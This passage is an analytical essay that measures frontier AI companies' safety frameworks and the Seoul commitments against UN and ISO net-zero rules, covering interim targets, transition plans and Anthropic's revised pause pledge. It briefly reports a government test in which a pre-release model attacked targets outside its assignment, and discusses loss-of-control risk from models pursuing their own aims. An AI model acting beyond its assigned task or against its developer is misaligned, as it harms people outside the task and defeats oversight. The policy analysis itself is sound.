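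By December 2025, ten of the sixteen original signatories had published a framework for severe risks, as had two of the four later ones. METR, The Midas Project and other outside groups could check the promise to publish because it named a document and a date. Few other provisions of the Seoul text can be checked so simply. No second deadline followed, so a signatory that published in February 2025 has had no dated goal under the commitments since then, and the commitments do not meet the UN criterion of regular interim targets.

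### Dates and capability triggers

Copying the climate schedule of five-year targets would not work for frontier AI commitments, because AI capabilities change much faster than emissions. If a company's emissions fall at a steady percentage rate and halve in ten years, they fall by about 29% in the first five. A five-year target therefore falls due while most of the original emissions remain and the company still has time to correct its course.

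One common measure of AI progress is the length of the tasks that a model can complete, which METR expresses as the time a skilled person would need for them. The UK AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) put the doubling time for one version of this measure at slightly over four months. A quantity that doubles every four months doubles three times a year:

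- after one year it has grown 2³ = 8-fold
- after five years it has grown 2¹⁵ = 32,768-fold

This is only an illustration. The trend may slow down, and the result is very sensitive to the doubling time. If task length doubled every six months, the five-year growth would be about 1,000-fold instead of 32,800-fold. A model that can complete tasks twice as long is also not necessarily twice as harmful, and a particular risk may hardly change for a year and then jump. But the uncertainty is itself a reason to doubt five-year targets, because nobody writing one could predict the task length of the models it would apply to within a factor of 30.

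In the climate example, the company's emissions take ten years to halve, so a five-year step covers half the halving time. If AI task length doubles every four months, this suggests that the equivalent step would be two months. Few companies could set, carry out and report on a new target every two months, although some already revise their frameworks almost that often. METR's *Published company policies* lists four versions of Anthropic's policy between February and May 2026. Wildeford similarly argues that the move from voluntary standards to law took decades in aviation, and that this pace may be too slow for AI.

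Interim targets also have a different purpose in AI. Emissions accumulate, so an early cut is valuable in itself. AI risk does not add up in the same way, because one dangerous model can cause a catastrophe even if the company's previous ten were safe. An interim target is useful mainly because it makes a developer prepare its safeguards before a model needs them. When to start preparing depends on how close the model is to a threshold and how long the preparation takes, so the target should be tied to capability instead of a fixed date.

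With steady growth, the calculation is simple:

trigger level = threshold × 2^(−preparation time ÷ doubling time)

Suppose the threshold is a score of 100 on some measure of capability, scores double every four months, and the developer needs six months to build and test its safeguards. The trigger for starting work is then 100 × 2^(−1.5), or about 35. A developer that starts at 35 will finish as its models reach 100. If it waits until 50, it will have only four months and will finish two months late.

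In practice, the developer should start even earlier, because growth may speed up. If the doubling time fell to three months, models would go from 35 to 100 in four and a half months, before the safeguards were ready. Stelling and colleagues recommend safety margins because dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly. A capability trigger also has no effect if the developer never runs the test, so it needs a timetable for testing.

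The Seoul text only partly provides for interim targets. Under paragraph II, companies commit to monitoring how close a model is to a breach, but not to acting as it gets closer. Some company frameworks go further and set lower levels that trigger safeguards before a model reaches the highest one. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by METR, developers should define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model has not yet reached, so that they always have a next target however fast their models improve.

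### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

A model has reached Critical, the top level of OpenAI's cybersecurity thresholds. The lower level, High, covers capabilities that significantly increase existing routes to severe harm. In the version METR quotes, Critical covers capabilities that bring a "meaningful risk" of severe harm by a "qualitatively new" route, one without precedent.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time, as a precaution (*GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, 2026). On 7 August, it announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for the unreleased GPT-6 Astra. Reuters reported that the company had paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its tightened controls (*OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra*, 2026). On 1 September, OpenAI named Astra its first model at the Critical level in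 cybersecurity (*Path to Astra*, 2026). Two days later, it began releasing the model to selected organisations, with paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and only a small group of testers can use the full cyber capabilities.

OpenAI's models went from High to Critical in about seven months. A five-year target set in February 2026 would not have affected the decision.

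OpenAI did much of what paragraph II calls for. It published the threshold well before the model existed, monitored how close Astra was to it, and gave a public warning more than three weeks before confirming the breach. The threshold is less clearly testable. Outsiders cannot easily determine whether a risk is "meaningful" or a threat "qualitatively new", so the finding depended on OpenAI's own judgement. The company judged against its commercial interest, but another developer with the same evidence and wording might have rated its model only High. The Future of Life Institute had advised OpenAI in July to make its thresholds measurable and to commit to notifying the authorities when a model crosses one.

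Paragraph IV is harder to apply. Its test is residual risk, so OpenAI could release a model that reaches a capability threshold and still keep its promise if its safeguards were strong enough. But OpenAI's threshold measures capability, and safeguards such as filters that block dangerous requests do not reduce what the underlying model can do, so Astra remains at the Critical level however good its filters are. To judge whether the remaining risk is tolerable, an outsider would need a second threshold, for the strength of the safeguards. OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk but does not specify a level that an outsider could check.

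On 28 September, more than three weeks after Astra's release began, the UK AI Security Institute publicly reported on tests of a pre-release version with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), the model carried out a complete attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of simulated runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The result shows how much depends on the filters. The released version has them on, so the result does not show that it is unsafe.

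OpenAI thus appears to have followed its published process, which is what paragraph IV literally requires. Neither the Seoul text nor OpenAI's framework gives outsiders a way to determine whether residual risk stayed below a tolerable level.

### Carbon credits and the benefits of a model

A developer whose model crosses a threshold might argue that the model does more good than harm. Astra can help attackers find software weaknesses, but it can also help defenders find and repair them, and it may speed up research unrelated to security. Climate policy has dealt with a similar argument in its rules on carbon credits.

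The UN group banned companies from counting credits towards interim targets because it was concerned that cheap credits and unclear rules would delay cuts in the companies' own emissions. It still encourages companies that are meeting their targets to also buy high-quality credits for their remaining emissions. Draft ISO 14060 also bars companies from using credits to claim that they have met a reduction target. It allows credits as one possible remedy for a missed interim target in specified circumstances, but the company must say publicly that it is in an adjustment period.

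Applied to AI, the rule would stop a developer from using unrelated benefits to offset a breached threshold. Progress in medicine does not make a cyberattack less likely, and the people who benefit from the medicine may not be the people harmed by the attack. The rule does not appear in the Seoul text, but the text is consistent with it. The phrase "societal benefit" appears only in paragraph VII, as a consideration in deciding what to publish.

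A company should weigh a model's benefits against its risks when it sets the threshold, because that is when it decides which risks are intolerable and has to explain its decision. Society accepts cars, aircraft and surgery because their benefits outweigh their risks, and a rule that ignored benefits would forbid many useful things. But if the company can weigh the benefits again after a breach, it counts them twice, and at a time when it has a finished model to sell.

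Defensive uses need separate treatment because they can reduce the same risk that the model creates. If a developer gives the maintainers of important software access to Astra first, and they repair the flaws it finds, attackers have fewer flaws to exploit. This resembles a cut in the company's own emissions more than a purchased credit, so it can reasonably count as a safeguard under paragraph III.

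The UN group's two minimum tests for carbon credits, additionality and permanence, would help to keep such claims accurate. Additionality means that the benefit would not have happened anyway, so repairs that the maintainers were about to make without Astra would not count. Permanence means that the benefit lasts, but a repair protects only machines whose owners install the update. A hospital that waits a year to install it remains exposed during that time to anyone with a similar model.

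## Safety frameworks judged as transition plans

A target commits an organisation to a result, and a transition plan explains how the organisation will reach it. An AI company's safety framework has to serve as its transition plan.

### What a climate plan must contain

The United Nations expert group wanted transition plans to make pledges concrete and to bring out the assumptions and obstacles behind them. Under its fourth recommendation, a company's plan must:

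- show which specific actions, across the value chain, will meet each near-, medium- and long-term target
- attach time-bound performance indicators to its emission cuts
- disclose how capital spending, research and investment fit the targets, and how the money divides between new assets and legacy or stranded ones
- explain who governs the transition, and describe how executive pay depends on the targets
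- give the approach to third-party verification
- outline what the company will do about gaps in its data

The company reports its progress every year, explains any change to the plan, and updates the whole plan every five years. The group also wanted companies to align their hiring and training with the plan.

The item on capital spending may be the most revealing. Suppose a steelmaker with a 2050 target plans to invest $1 billion over the next five years, and $900 million of that is for rebuilding coal-fired furnaces that run for decades. A reader can see that the spending plan contradicts the target long before an emissions report would prove it.

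At the COP29 climate conference in 2024, Guterres urged all companies, investors, cities and regions to produce transition plans by COP30 a year later, in line with the UN High-Level Expert Group's recommendations. The ISO guidelines also include a clause on what mitigation plans should contain, but it contains only recommendations.

### The Seoul paragraphs beside the list

The table shows each item next to the closest wording in the UK government text. The judgements are interpretations of that wording and are not taken from any published assessment.

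| Item in a climate plan | Nearest Seoul wording | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions for each target | III: companies articulate how they will identify and implement mitigations | Partly met |
| Time-bound indicators | V: they should have processes to monitor whether mitigations are adequate; no dates | Partly met |
| Capital and research spending | V: they "continually invest" in their ability to manage risk; no amounts | Partly met |
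| Staff and skills | VI: they assign roles and "sufficient resources" | Partly met |
| Governance | VI and VII: they maintain internal governance and are open about it | Met |
| Executive pay | None | Absent |
| Verification approach | VIII: they explain how, "if at all", outsiders take part | Partly met |
| Gaps in data | V: they invest in risk assessment and contribute to the science | Met |
| Annual progress reports | VII: they are publicly transparent about implementation; no frequency | Partly met |
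| Five-year updates | Opening passage: approaches may evolve, with public reasons | Partly met |

Paragraph I, on assessing risks, corresponds to a greenhouse gas inventory, which a company needs before it can plan emissions cuts. Paragraph IV, on what to do when a model reaches a threshold, has no counterpart in the UN group's list. The AI pledge is better designed on this point, because the list does not require companies to have a procedure for when their emissions are too high.

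Paragraph III is weak because a company can satisfy it by describing how it will choose safeguards, without naming any. A climate plan written this way would explain how the company will choose its emission cuts, but not what they are. This is partly excusable in AI, where the right safeguard for a future model may not exist yet. But many safeguards do exist, and a company could name those and mark the rest as unsolved, much as the UN group asks a company that relies on carbon removals to explain why it needs them.

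"Sufficient resources" in paragraph VI is harder to excuse, because the company alone decides what is sufficient. A developer with 20 model testers, each working 48 weeks a year, can give each model 240 person-weeks of testing if it releases four models a year, but only 80 if it releases twelve. Testing per model would fall by two thirds, yet the framework would be unchanged and the company could still call its resources sufficient. Better tools might make up the difference, but without these figures outsiders would not know to ask whether they do.

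### What the twelve frameworks have in common

The companies' own frameworks could fill these gaps in the Seoul text. In December 2025, METR compared the twelve published frameworks on nine elements. All twelve companies describe deployment safeguards, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Eleven, all but Naver, cover the security of model weights. Nine set capability thresholds, nine give the timing or frequency of evaluations, and nine set conditions for halting deployment. Eight set conditions for halting development. Only seven address full elicitation, which means testing a model without underestimating what it can do.

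None of METR's nine headings concerns budgets, staffing or pay. METR was listing what the frameworks share, so it might have left out a provision found in only one or two of them. Still, a comparison of climate transition plans would normally include a heading for money.

Such a count also shows only that a company has addressed a subject. Stelling and colleagues gave seven of the same twelve companies 10% or less on the frequency of evaluations because those companies committed to no regular schedule, so at least four of the nine companies that METR credits with this element must be among those seven. Both findings can be right, since a company that promises to test "before deployment" has specified when it will run one test but not how often it will repeat it.

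### How the SaferAI study scored them

The SaferAI study is the most detailed published attempt to measure that difference. Stelling and colleagues drew their 65 criteria from an earlier scheme by Campos and others, which combines risk management from older industries with newer practices from AI. They call the result an aspirational benchmark, and they chose it because regulators, investors and the public may come to expect the same assurance from AI companies as from other dangerous industries.

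The study scored each company on each criterion at 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, for 780 scores in all. A score of 25% means the framework addresses the criterion partially, with few details, and 50% means it has a structured approach with important gaps. Firm promises scored higher than phrases such as "we may consider". Two researchers assigned the initial scores, and two others checked them for consistency. The study averaged the scores within four areas, giving more weight to the criteria the researchers thought more important, and weighted the four areas equally.

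Anthropic came first with 34%, ahead of OpenAI with 33%, G42 with 24%, Meta with 21% and Google DeepMind with 20%. Cohere came last with 8%, and the median was 18%. The study discloses that SaferAI helped G42 write its framework, which is a reason for caution about G42's third place. The researchers published a quotation and their reasoning for each score, so readers can check G42's marks for themselves.

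| Area | Lowest and highest score | Median | Best existing practices combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 7% to 32% | 16% | 47% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 5% to 28% | 17% | 39% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards) | 5% to 41% | 21% | 54% |
| Risk governance | 7% to 49% | 20% | 75% |

The last column shows what a company would score if it copied the best existing provision on every criterion. This overall score is 51% in the study's abstract and 54% in its results. They differ because the combined score for risk analysis is 28% in the summary and 39% in the results. Averaging the four equally weighted areas gives 51% with the first figure and 53.75% with the second.

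The higher figure is probably right. OpenAI alone scored 28% on risk analysis, and Meta scored higher than OpenAI on at least one criterion in that area, so combining their best provisions must give more than 28%. On either figure, a company could nearly triple the median score using only provisions that competitors have already published.

This is a good answer to a company that calls stronger commitments impractical, although copying a provision on paper is easier than making it work in a different organisation. It also measures only what is feasible, which falls short of what is enough, since even the combined framework would leave nearly half of the benchmark unmet.

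### The weakest areas

Most companies plan for the dangers they already know about, much as a company might carefully count carbon dioxide in its climate plan but never check for methane. Nine of the twelve scored zero on committing to look for previously unknown kinds of risk, and the other three scored at most 10%.

Safeguards against loss of control, meaning a model that pursues its own aims against its developer's wishes, had a median score of 6%. Companies mostly described research they intended to do. Anthropic promised to develop "an affirmative case" that a model that could do this was safe, but gave no road map for producing one. Google DeepMind wrote that it was "actively researching approaches". These statements describe an unsolved problem honestly, but they are not yet a plan. A company that expects to soon build such models needs to explain what it will do if the research fails.

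Some plans for keeping model weights secure were much better. Amazon scored 74% after describing its security measures over nearly three pages, including its encryption standards. xAI scored zero for stating only that it had "implemented appropriate information security standards". No company scored more than 40% for safeguards against misuse. Stelling and colleagues suggest that security teams could borrow established protocols from cybersecurity, while misuse safeguards have no such precedent.

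Companies could also borrow governance practices, yet the median governance score was only 20%. Only Anthropic had a clearly dedicated executive for these risks, and only G42 had a formal management risk committee. Seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, scored zero on internal audit. Size and experience did not seem to help much. Google DeepMind scored 12% on governance and Meta 15%, while the much smaller G42 scored 38%.

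Better governance would also be the quickest way for most companies to raise their scores. Microsoft, which scored 25% on governance and 18% overall, could adopt the best existing governance provisions without solving any scientific problem. If it did so and changed nothing else, its governance score would rise to 75% and its overall score to about 31%, which would put it in third place.

### What the scores cannot show

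The study grades only written frameworks, so a careful company with a thin framework can score below a careless company with a detailed one. In 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a model card, the usual report on a model's tests and limits. This broke the commitment in xAI's framework to share evaluation results, but it did not lower the company's score.

A good score does not prove that a provision is effective, either. A company would score well for defining its capability thresholds clearly, even if it set them so high that no test would catch a dangerous model in time. It would also score well for promising outside audits, even if it then hired auditors who lacked the expertise.

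The ranking also depends on what is measured. Meta finished one point ahead of Google DeepMind in this study, but AI Lab Watch, an earlier scorecard that covers more than the frameworks, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. Stelling and colleagues explain that Meta made more explicit commitments on risk modelling and monitoring, while Google DeepMind relied on wording such as "may be updated if deemed necessary". Neither ranking is wrong, but a one-point difference in wording should not decide which company is considered safer.

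There is also reason to be careful about rewarding firm language. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading in model capabilities. Smaller developers may have good ideas for the leaders to copy, or, as the researchers also suggest, a company may find it easier to publish ambitious promises when it is under less pressure to carry them out. Leading companies, by contrast, may have reason to promise less. California can now fine a large developer up to $1 million for violating its own framework, so a cautious lawyer might change "will" to "may" throughout, which would lower the company's score even if nobody there behaved differently.

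The scores can still help in judging a pledge. A transition plan is supposed to let outsiders know in advance what a company will do, and a vague plan fails at that even when the company behaves well. A climate plan has to support both internal learning and accountability, but Stelling and colleagues conclude that the current safety frameworks may work better for companies' internal learning than for holding them to account.

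### OpenAI's framework against the list

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is a good test because it scored close to the top. The discussion below covers Version 2, which was in force when METR made its comparison in December 2025 and which SaferAI also scored.

A climate plan should set out actions for each target, and OpenAI's framework does this in outline by giving its High and Critical levels separate consequences. For misuse, OpenAI also specifies that safeguards should resist attempts to bypass them, detect harmful use, and restrict some access to vetted users. But Stelling and colleagues point out that OpenAI lists the safeguards themselves only as "potential" ones, without committing to them. OpenAI details security measures for High models but not for Critical ones, so the plan was least specific about the level that GPT-6 Astra would reach nine months later.

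OpenAI ties its safeguards to launches and thresholds instead of dates, which suits AI better, but its framework has no measure of progress between them. A steelmaker can report that it has converted two of its five furnaces. OpenAI could similarly report what share of its planned Critical-level safeguards it has built and tested while its best model is still at High.

Governance is the strongest part of OpenAI's framework. Staff compile separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, and an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews them and makes recommendations. OpenAI's leadership then decides, "including accepting residual risks". A committee of the board can review the decision, and the board can reverse it. The UN group asked companies to explain their governance structure, and OpenAI has done so. One weakness is that the leadership may decide without the advisory group.

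The framework provides for independent security audits of High models and outside stress tests of safeguards, so it at least addresses the verification item. Instead of annual reports, OpenAI promises to publish test results and its reasons for deployment with each "major" launch, which at the current pace of releases means more than one report a year. This promise does not oblige OpenAI to report on its preparations for unlaunched models, the forward-looking part of a transition plan.

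Version 2 does not appear to set a budget for safety work, reserve computing power or staff for it, or link executives' pay to carrying out the framework. On this reading, OpenAI meets the governance item, partly meets those on actions, indicators, verification and reporting, and misses those on money and pay. Other companies may do no better. The closest that Stelling and colleagues come to quoting a resource provision is from the version of Anthropic's policy in force until February 2026, under which a senior officer oversaw "the allocation of sufficient resources". Making one person responsible for resources is useful, but the provision repeats the Seoul wording and gives no amount.

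### Computing power, staff and pay

An AI developer's equivalent of capital spending is mostly computing power. It is expensive, teams inside the company compete for it, and a safety team needs it to test large models properly and train better safeguards. A developer that followed the UN rule would disclose what share of its computing power and staff goes to safety work, and how much of its executives' pay depends on that work.

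The shares should appear alongside absolute amounts. Suppose a developer has 100 units of computing power and gives 10 to safety. Two years later it has 300 units and gives 15 to safety. The share has fallen from 10% to 5%, but the safety team has 50% more computing power. Which figure matters depends on the work. Searching for new kinds of risk may need a roughly fixed amount of computing power. But if the developer is using the other 285 units to produce more or larger models, each model needs testing, and the falling share is a warning.

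Companies would also have to agree on what counts as safety work. Training a model to follow instructions makes it both less dangerous and easier to sell, and a company that wanted to inflate its figure could count all of it. Climate policy has the same difficulty with "green" investment, and the UN group suggested measuring spending against a regional or national taxonomy, an official list of the activities that qualify. AI has no such list, but a developer could avoid most of the argument by counting only the evaluations, safeguards, weight security and monitoring of models in use that its own framework requires.

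A more modest disclosure would cover one model at a time. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025), a paper on the Seoul commitments, proposes that developers share which internal groups and outside bodies will test a model, with what resources and support, and for how many weeks or months. These figures would reveal the shrinking test team in the earlier example. They are also hard to inflate, because the testers know how long they had. Some developers would object that the figures reveal their release plans to competitors, but under paragraph VII of the Seoul text they could share such details with their home governments instead of the public.

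Tying executive pay to AI safety needs more care than tying it to emissions. An executive whose bonus depends on cutting emissions has a reason to cut them, and independent checks of the figures make cheating harder. If an AI executive lost a bonus whenever a model crossed a threshold, the easiest way to protect the bonus would be to weaken the tests, most of which the company designs itself. A safer bonus would depend on steps that somebody else can confirm, such as giving outside testers the promised number of weeks. The executive would then gain nothing from a reassuring result and would lose money by rushing the tests.

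## Stopping, missing a target and rewriting the pledge

### Climate rules for missed targets

A pledge is easier to believe if its maker has said in advance what will happen if the plan fails. The UN High-Level Expert Group gave much of the responsibility for dealing with failure to voluntary initiatives, the campaigns and alliances that companies join when they pledge net zero. If a member falls short, the initiative should first work with it to help it improve and, if that doesn't work, remove it through a transparent process.

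Draft ISO 14060 deals with the company's public claim instead of its membership. ISO accepts that circumstances can prevent an organisation from fully meeting an interim target, and lets it keep its claim for a limited "adjustment period" on these conditions:

- the period lasts at most three years
- the organisation may have at most two such periods, and not in succession
- it publicly states that it is in an adjustment period whenever it makes the claim
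- it takes remedial action, such as planning its return to the original pathway or paying for additional emission cuts

An organisation that overshoots its target by more than the permitted amount must withdraw its claim that its progress is "net zero aligned". Suppose a company promised to cut its yearly emissions from 100 units to 70 by 2031, with a permitted overshoot of 5. If it reaches 74, it can keep making the claim until 2034 while it catches up. If it is still at 90, it must withdraw the claim.

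### The promise to stop in the Seoul text

The only drastic remedy in the Seoul commitments is paragraph IV's promise to stop "in the extreme". A company has to stop only if it tests the model properly, accepts that the model has reached a threshold, and concludes that no available safeguard would be enough. It has a commercial reason to be lenient at each step.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund identify this incentive in Anthropic's old safety framework. Reaching a higher threshold would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had a reason not to declare that it had reached one.

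The Seoul text gives nobody the power to declare a breach or remove a signatory. The UK government's web page for the commitments records new signatories but no removals, even though eight of the twenty signatories still had no safety framework in December 2025. Under the UN rule, somebody would have contacted these companies soon after the deadline and eventually removed any that did not respond.

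The commitments have no procedure for handling failure, only a clause under which approaches "may evolve" if signatories publish their reasons. The clause covers the approaches in all eight paragraphs, including the promise to stop, and leaves only the three broad outcomes fixed. An AI company that missed a target could therefore revise it, publish its reasons and argue that it had followed the Seoul text, whereas a company that missed a 2030 climate target could not remedy the failure by explaining why it had moved the target to 2035.

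In a minor example from October 2024, Anthropic disclosed in its first review of its own conduct that it had completed its latest evaluations three days after a three-month deadline. In the same update, it extended the interval to six months, saying the shorter one had led to rushed testing. The delay was trivial and the explanation is plausible. But the company had missed a target and then set itself an easier one, and outsiders had only its own account of whether testing would improve.

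### Anthropic's pause pledge before 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic changed its much more important pledge to pause. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included the words "we commit to pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models". The pledge applied if Anthropic's ability to build larger models outstripped its ability to follow its own safety procedures.

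Anthropic described version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks "below acceptable levels". Under the policy, if a model needed the stricter safeguards called ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3) and they were not ready, Anthropic would first try interim measures, such as blocking some responses or using a weaker model for a dangerous subject. If these were inadequate, it would withdraw the model from use or, if the problem was security, delete its weights. It would also pause training of any comparable or more capable model until the ASL-3 security measures were in place. The policy was much more specific than paragraph IV, and Anthropic wrote that it helped to satisfy the company's Seoul commitments.

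Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. That same month, version 2.2 narrowed the security standard so that it no longer had to stop sophisticated insiders, such as employees with lasting access to the systems that handle model weights. Anthropic argued that too few employees could steal a model to affect the risk significantly. This could be a correction or a convenient change just before the standard took effect, and the Seoul text does not distinguish between the two.

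The next threshold was the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached it, the company would have had to present an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling it out was becoming harder and required more subjective judgment than it would like. It published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later it replaced the policy, removing the threshold and the obligation. The timing does not establish a motive, since rewriting the whole policy presumably took longer than two weeks.

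### Version 3.0 and the reasons for it

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, separates what the company plans to do on its own from what it recommends for the whole industry. On its own, Anthropic will maintain protections at least as strong as ASL-3, publish regular risk reports and keep a public "roadmap" of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". The stricter measures, including security strong enough to resist well-resourced attackers, are now recommendations for every frontier developer, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow them alone. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place.

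Anthropic still firmly promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a "highly capable" model, which version 3.0 defines as one that could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay if it has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong safety case, and its own safeguards are worse than theirs.

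Neither promise applies to the most likely hard case, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. In that case, Anthropic may proceed even if it considers the industry's overall risk high. If it relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to the risk, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic with its competitors and describe its efforts to secure regulation.

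| Version | When Anthropic would stop | What a careless competitor changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | When its safety procedures could not keep up with its models | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency" |
| 2.2 (May 2025) | When it could not keep risks at acceptable levels | It might lower its safeguards if the competitor passed, or was about to pass, a threshold without equivalent ones |
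| 3.0 (February 2026) | When it had a clear lead, or when all close competitors had strong safety cases | No firm promise to stop applied |
| 3.4 (July 2026) | As in 3.0, and it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases | As in 3.0 |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons in its post announcing version 3.0. The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests for biological weapons, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests did not show that the risk was high either. Laboratory studies took so long that more powerful models were available before the studies finished.

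Governments had also done less than Anthropic had hoped, and some of the safeguards it expected to need looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. The research institute RAND had described the highest security level in its study as "currently not possible" and likely to need help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined its future safety levels loosely enough to meet them easily, but decided that this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

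Competition was the main reason. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others continued with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace and the one that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

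Anthropic has continued to change the wording. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause in cases the policy did not cover. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the latest reviewed here, includes the sentence about strongly considering a pause. This is a useful statement of intent, but a company can keep a promise to consider pausing without ever pausing.

Anthropic also redefined "highly capable" in April and July, which affects when its promises to delay apply. Under the July definition, a model does not meet the threshold if AI tools make research dramatically faster than it would be without them but the overall pace of progress stays constant. Anthropic explained that the threshold is meant to identify the start of runaway self-improvement, and that a steady pace could be a reason to expect that pace to continue. The new definition may well be better,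 but it also means a promise can take effect later even though its wording hasn't changed.

### Whether Anthropic broke a promise

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke promises that other people had relied on. He quotes Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of the company, who reports that employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that Anthropic had bound itself in advance through the policy. Some of them said the company was ready to pause if it could not protect its models against state-backed hackers. Habryka also thinks the old policy was unworkable and Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he believes a company should answer for having made a promise even when it is right to break it.

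Holden Karnofsky, who led the development of version 3.0, defended it in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had specifically warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression of a binding promise. Commenters on the LessWrong copy disagreed over whether earlier language about delaying development "if needed" meant that a company would delay alone.

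This defence is only partly convincing. Under version 2.2, Anthropic could lower its safeguards if a competitor passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent protections and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic did not claim in version 3.0 that this had happened. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which a careful company stops while others press ahead, "has not yet arisen". It therefore relied on its general right to revise the policy, and based the revision on a forecast about its competitors.

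On the available evidence, Anthropic withdrew its promise before the promise required it to pause. This is better than quietly breaking it just before a release, and even Mowshowitz credits the company for announcing the change in advance. Williams and Freund, who were critical at first, also came to prefer an honest revision to a pledge the company would not keep. They still worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks without adding reports and a roadmap like Anthropic's new ones.

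But the original pledge was valuable because it would restrain Anthropic when the company had a lot to lose by stopping. If a company can withdraw such a pledge whenever it expects to lose too much by keeping it, outsiders should treat the pledge more as a forecast of what the company will do than as a constraint.

### The Seoul clause and the ISO rule applied

Anthropic followed the procedure in the Seoul clause on change by publishing the new policy on the day it took effect and explaining its reasons at length. A strict reader might object that the clause refers to developments in science, whereas Anthropic's main reasons were competition and politics. The ambiguity of its tests is a scientific reason, but that ambiguity alone would not have required Anthropic to make its promise depend on competitors.

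It is more doubtful whether the new policy still satisfies paragraph IV. The Seoul text makes no exception for a company whose competitors have not stopped. Anthropic could answer that paragraph II lets companies define their thresholds using various risk factors, including the danger their models add to what already exists. But on that reading, paragraph IV would require less of a company as its competitors became more dangerous, and would be weakest when the risk was greatest. The more natural reading is that version 3.0 falls short of paragraph IV in a close race. This is a judgement from the texts, and no official body exists to confirm or reject it.

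The ISO rule gives a clearer answer. Suppose Anthropic's claim was that it would keep the risks from its models at acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. The rule would let it keep this claim during an adjustment period only if it said publicly that it was off course, planned its return and met a deadline. Anthropic has made the public statement, and its roadmap is part of a plan. But it has set no date for restoring the old pledge, so it would have to withdraw the claim.

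Anthropic has done so in its own policy by deleting the sentence about acceptable levels. Version 3.0 also omits the earlier statement that the policy helps to satisfy the Seoul commitments. Anthropic is still on the Seoul list, and paragraph IV still contains the promise made in Anthropic's name, so a reader who looks only at the government's page would not know that anything had changed.

The ISO time limit would need to be shorter for AI. At the four-month doubling time used earlier to test five-year targets, the length of tasks that models can complete would double nine times during a three-year adjustment period, a 512-fold increase. A period of a few months, ending before the next major release, would better fit the rule's purpose.

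### Promises that depend on competitors

Other companies' frameworks have similar clauses. Version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Under Google DeepMind's less specific framework of February 2025, the company's adoption of its own protocols may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

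Meta built the comparison into the threshold itself. Under its 2025 framework, the threshold depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a competitor's equally dangerous model could keep Meta's below it. OpenAI has to announce when it uses its exception, but Meta could reach the same result through an ordinary risk assessment without alerting outsiders.

The argument for these clauses is that a developer that pauses alone may achieve little except to give competitors the lead. At that four-month doubling time, a developer that starts level with a competitor and pauses for two weeks falls about 8% behind. After six months, the competitor's models can complete tasks 2.8 times as long. Customers and researchers might then move to the less careful company, and the world would face much the same danger with fewer safeguards. A conditional promise can also encourage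 cooperation, since each company knows that if it holds back, the others will too.

Cooperation becomes difficult if every company waits for another to act first. If two developers each promise to adopt a costly safeguard once the other has it, both can keep their promises forever without adopting it. The problem gets worse with more competitors. If Anthropic has a 90% chance of obtaining strong evidence about any one competitor's safety measures, its chance of obtaining it for all five relevant competitors is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, assuming the chances are independent. A promise that depends on having this evidence for all five can therefore fail to apply even if all five are behaving well.

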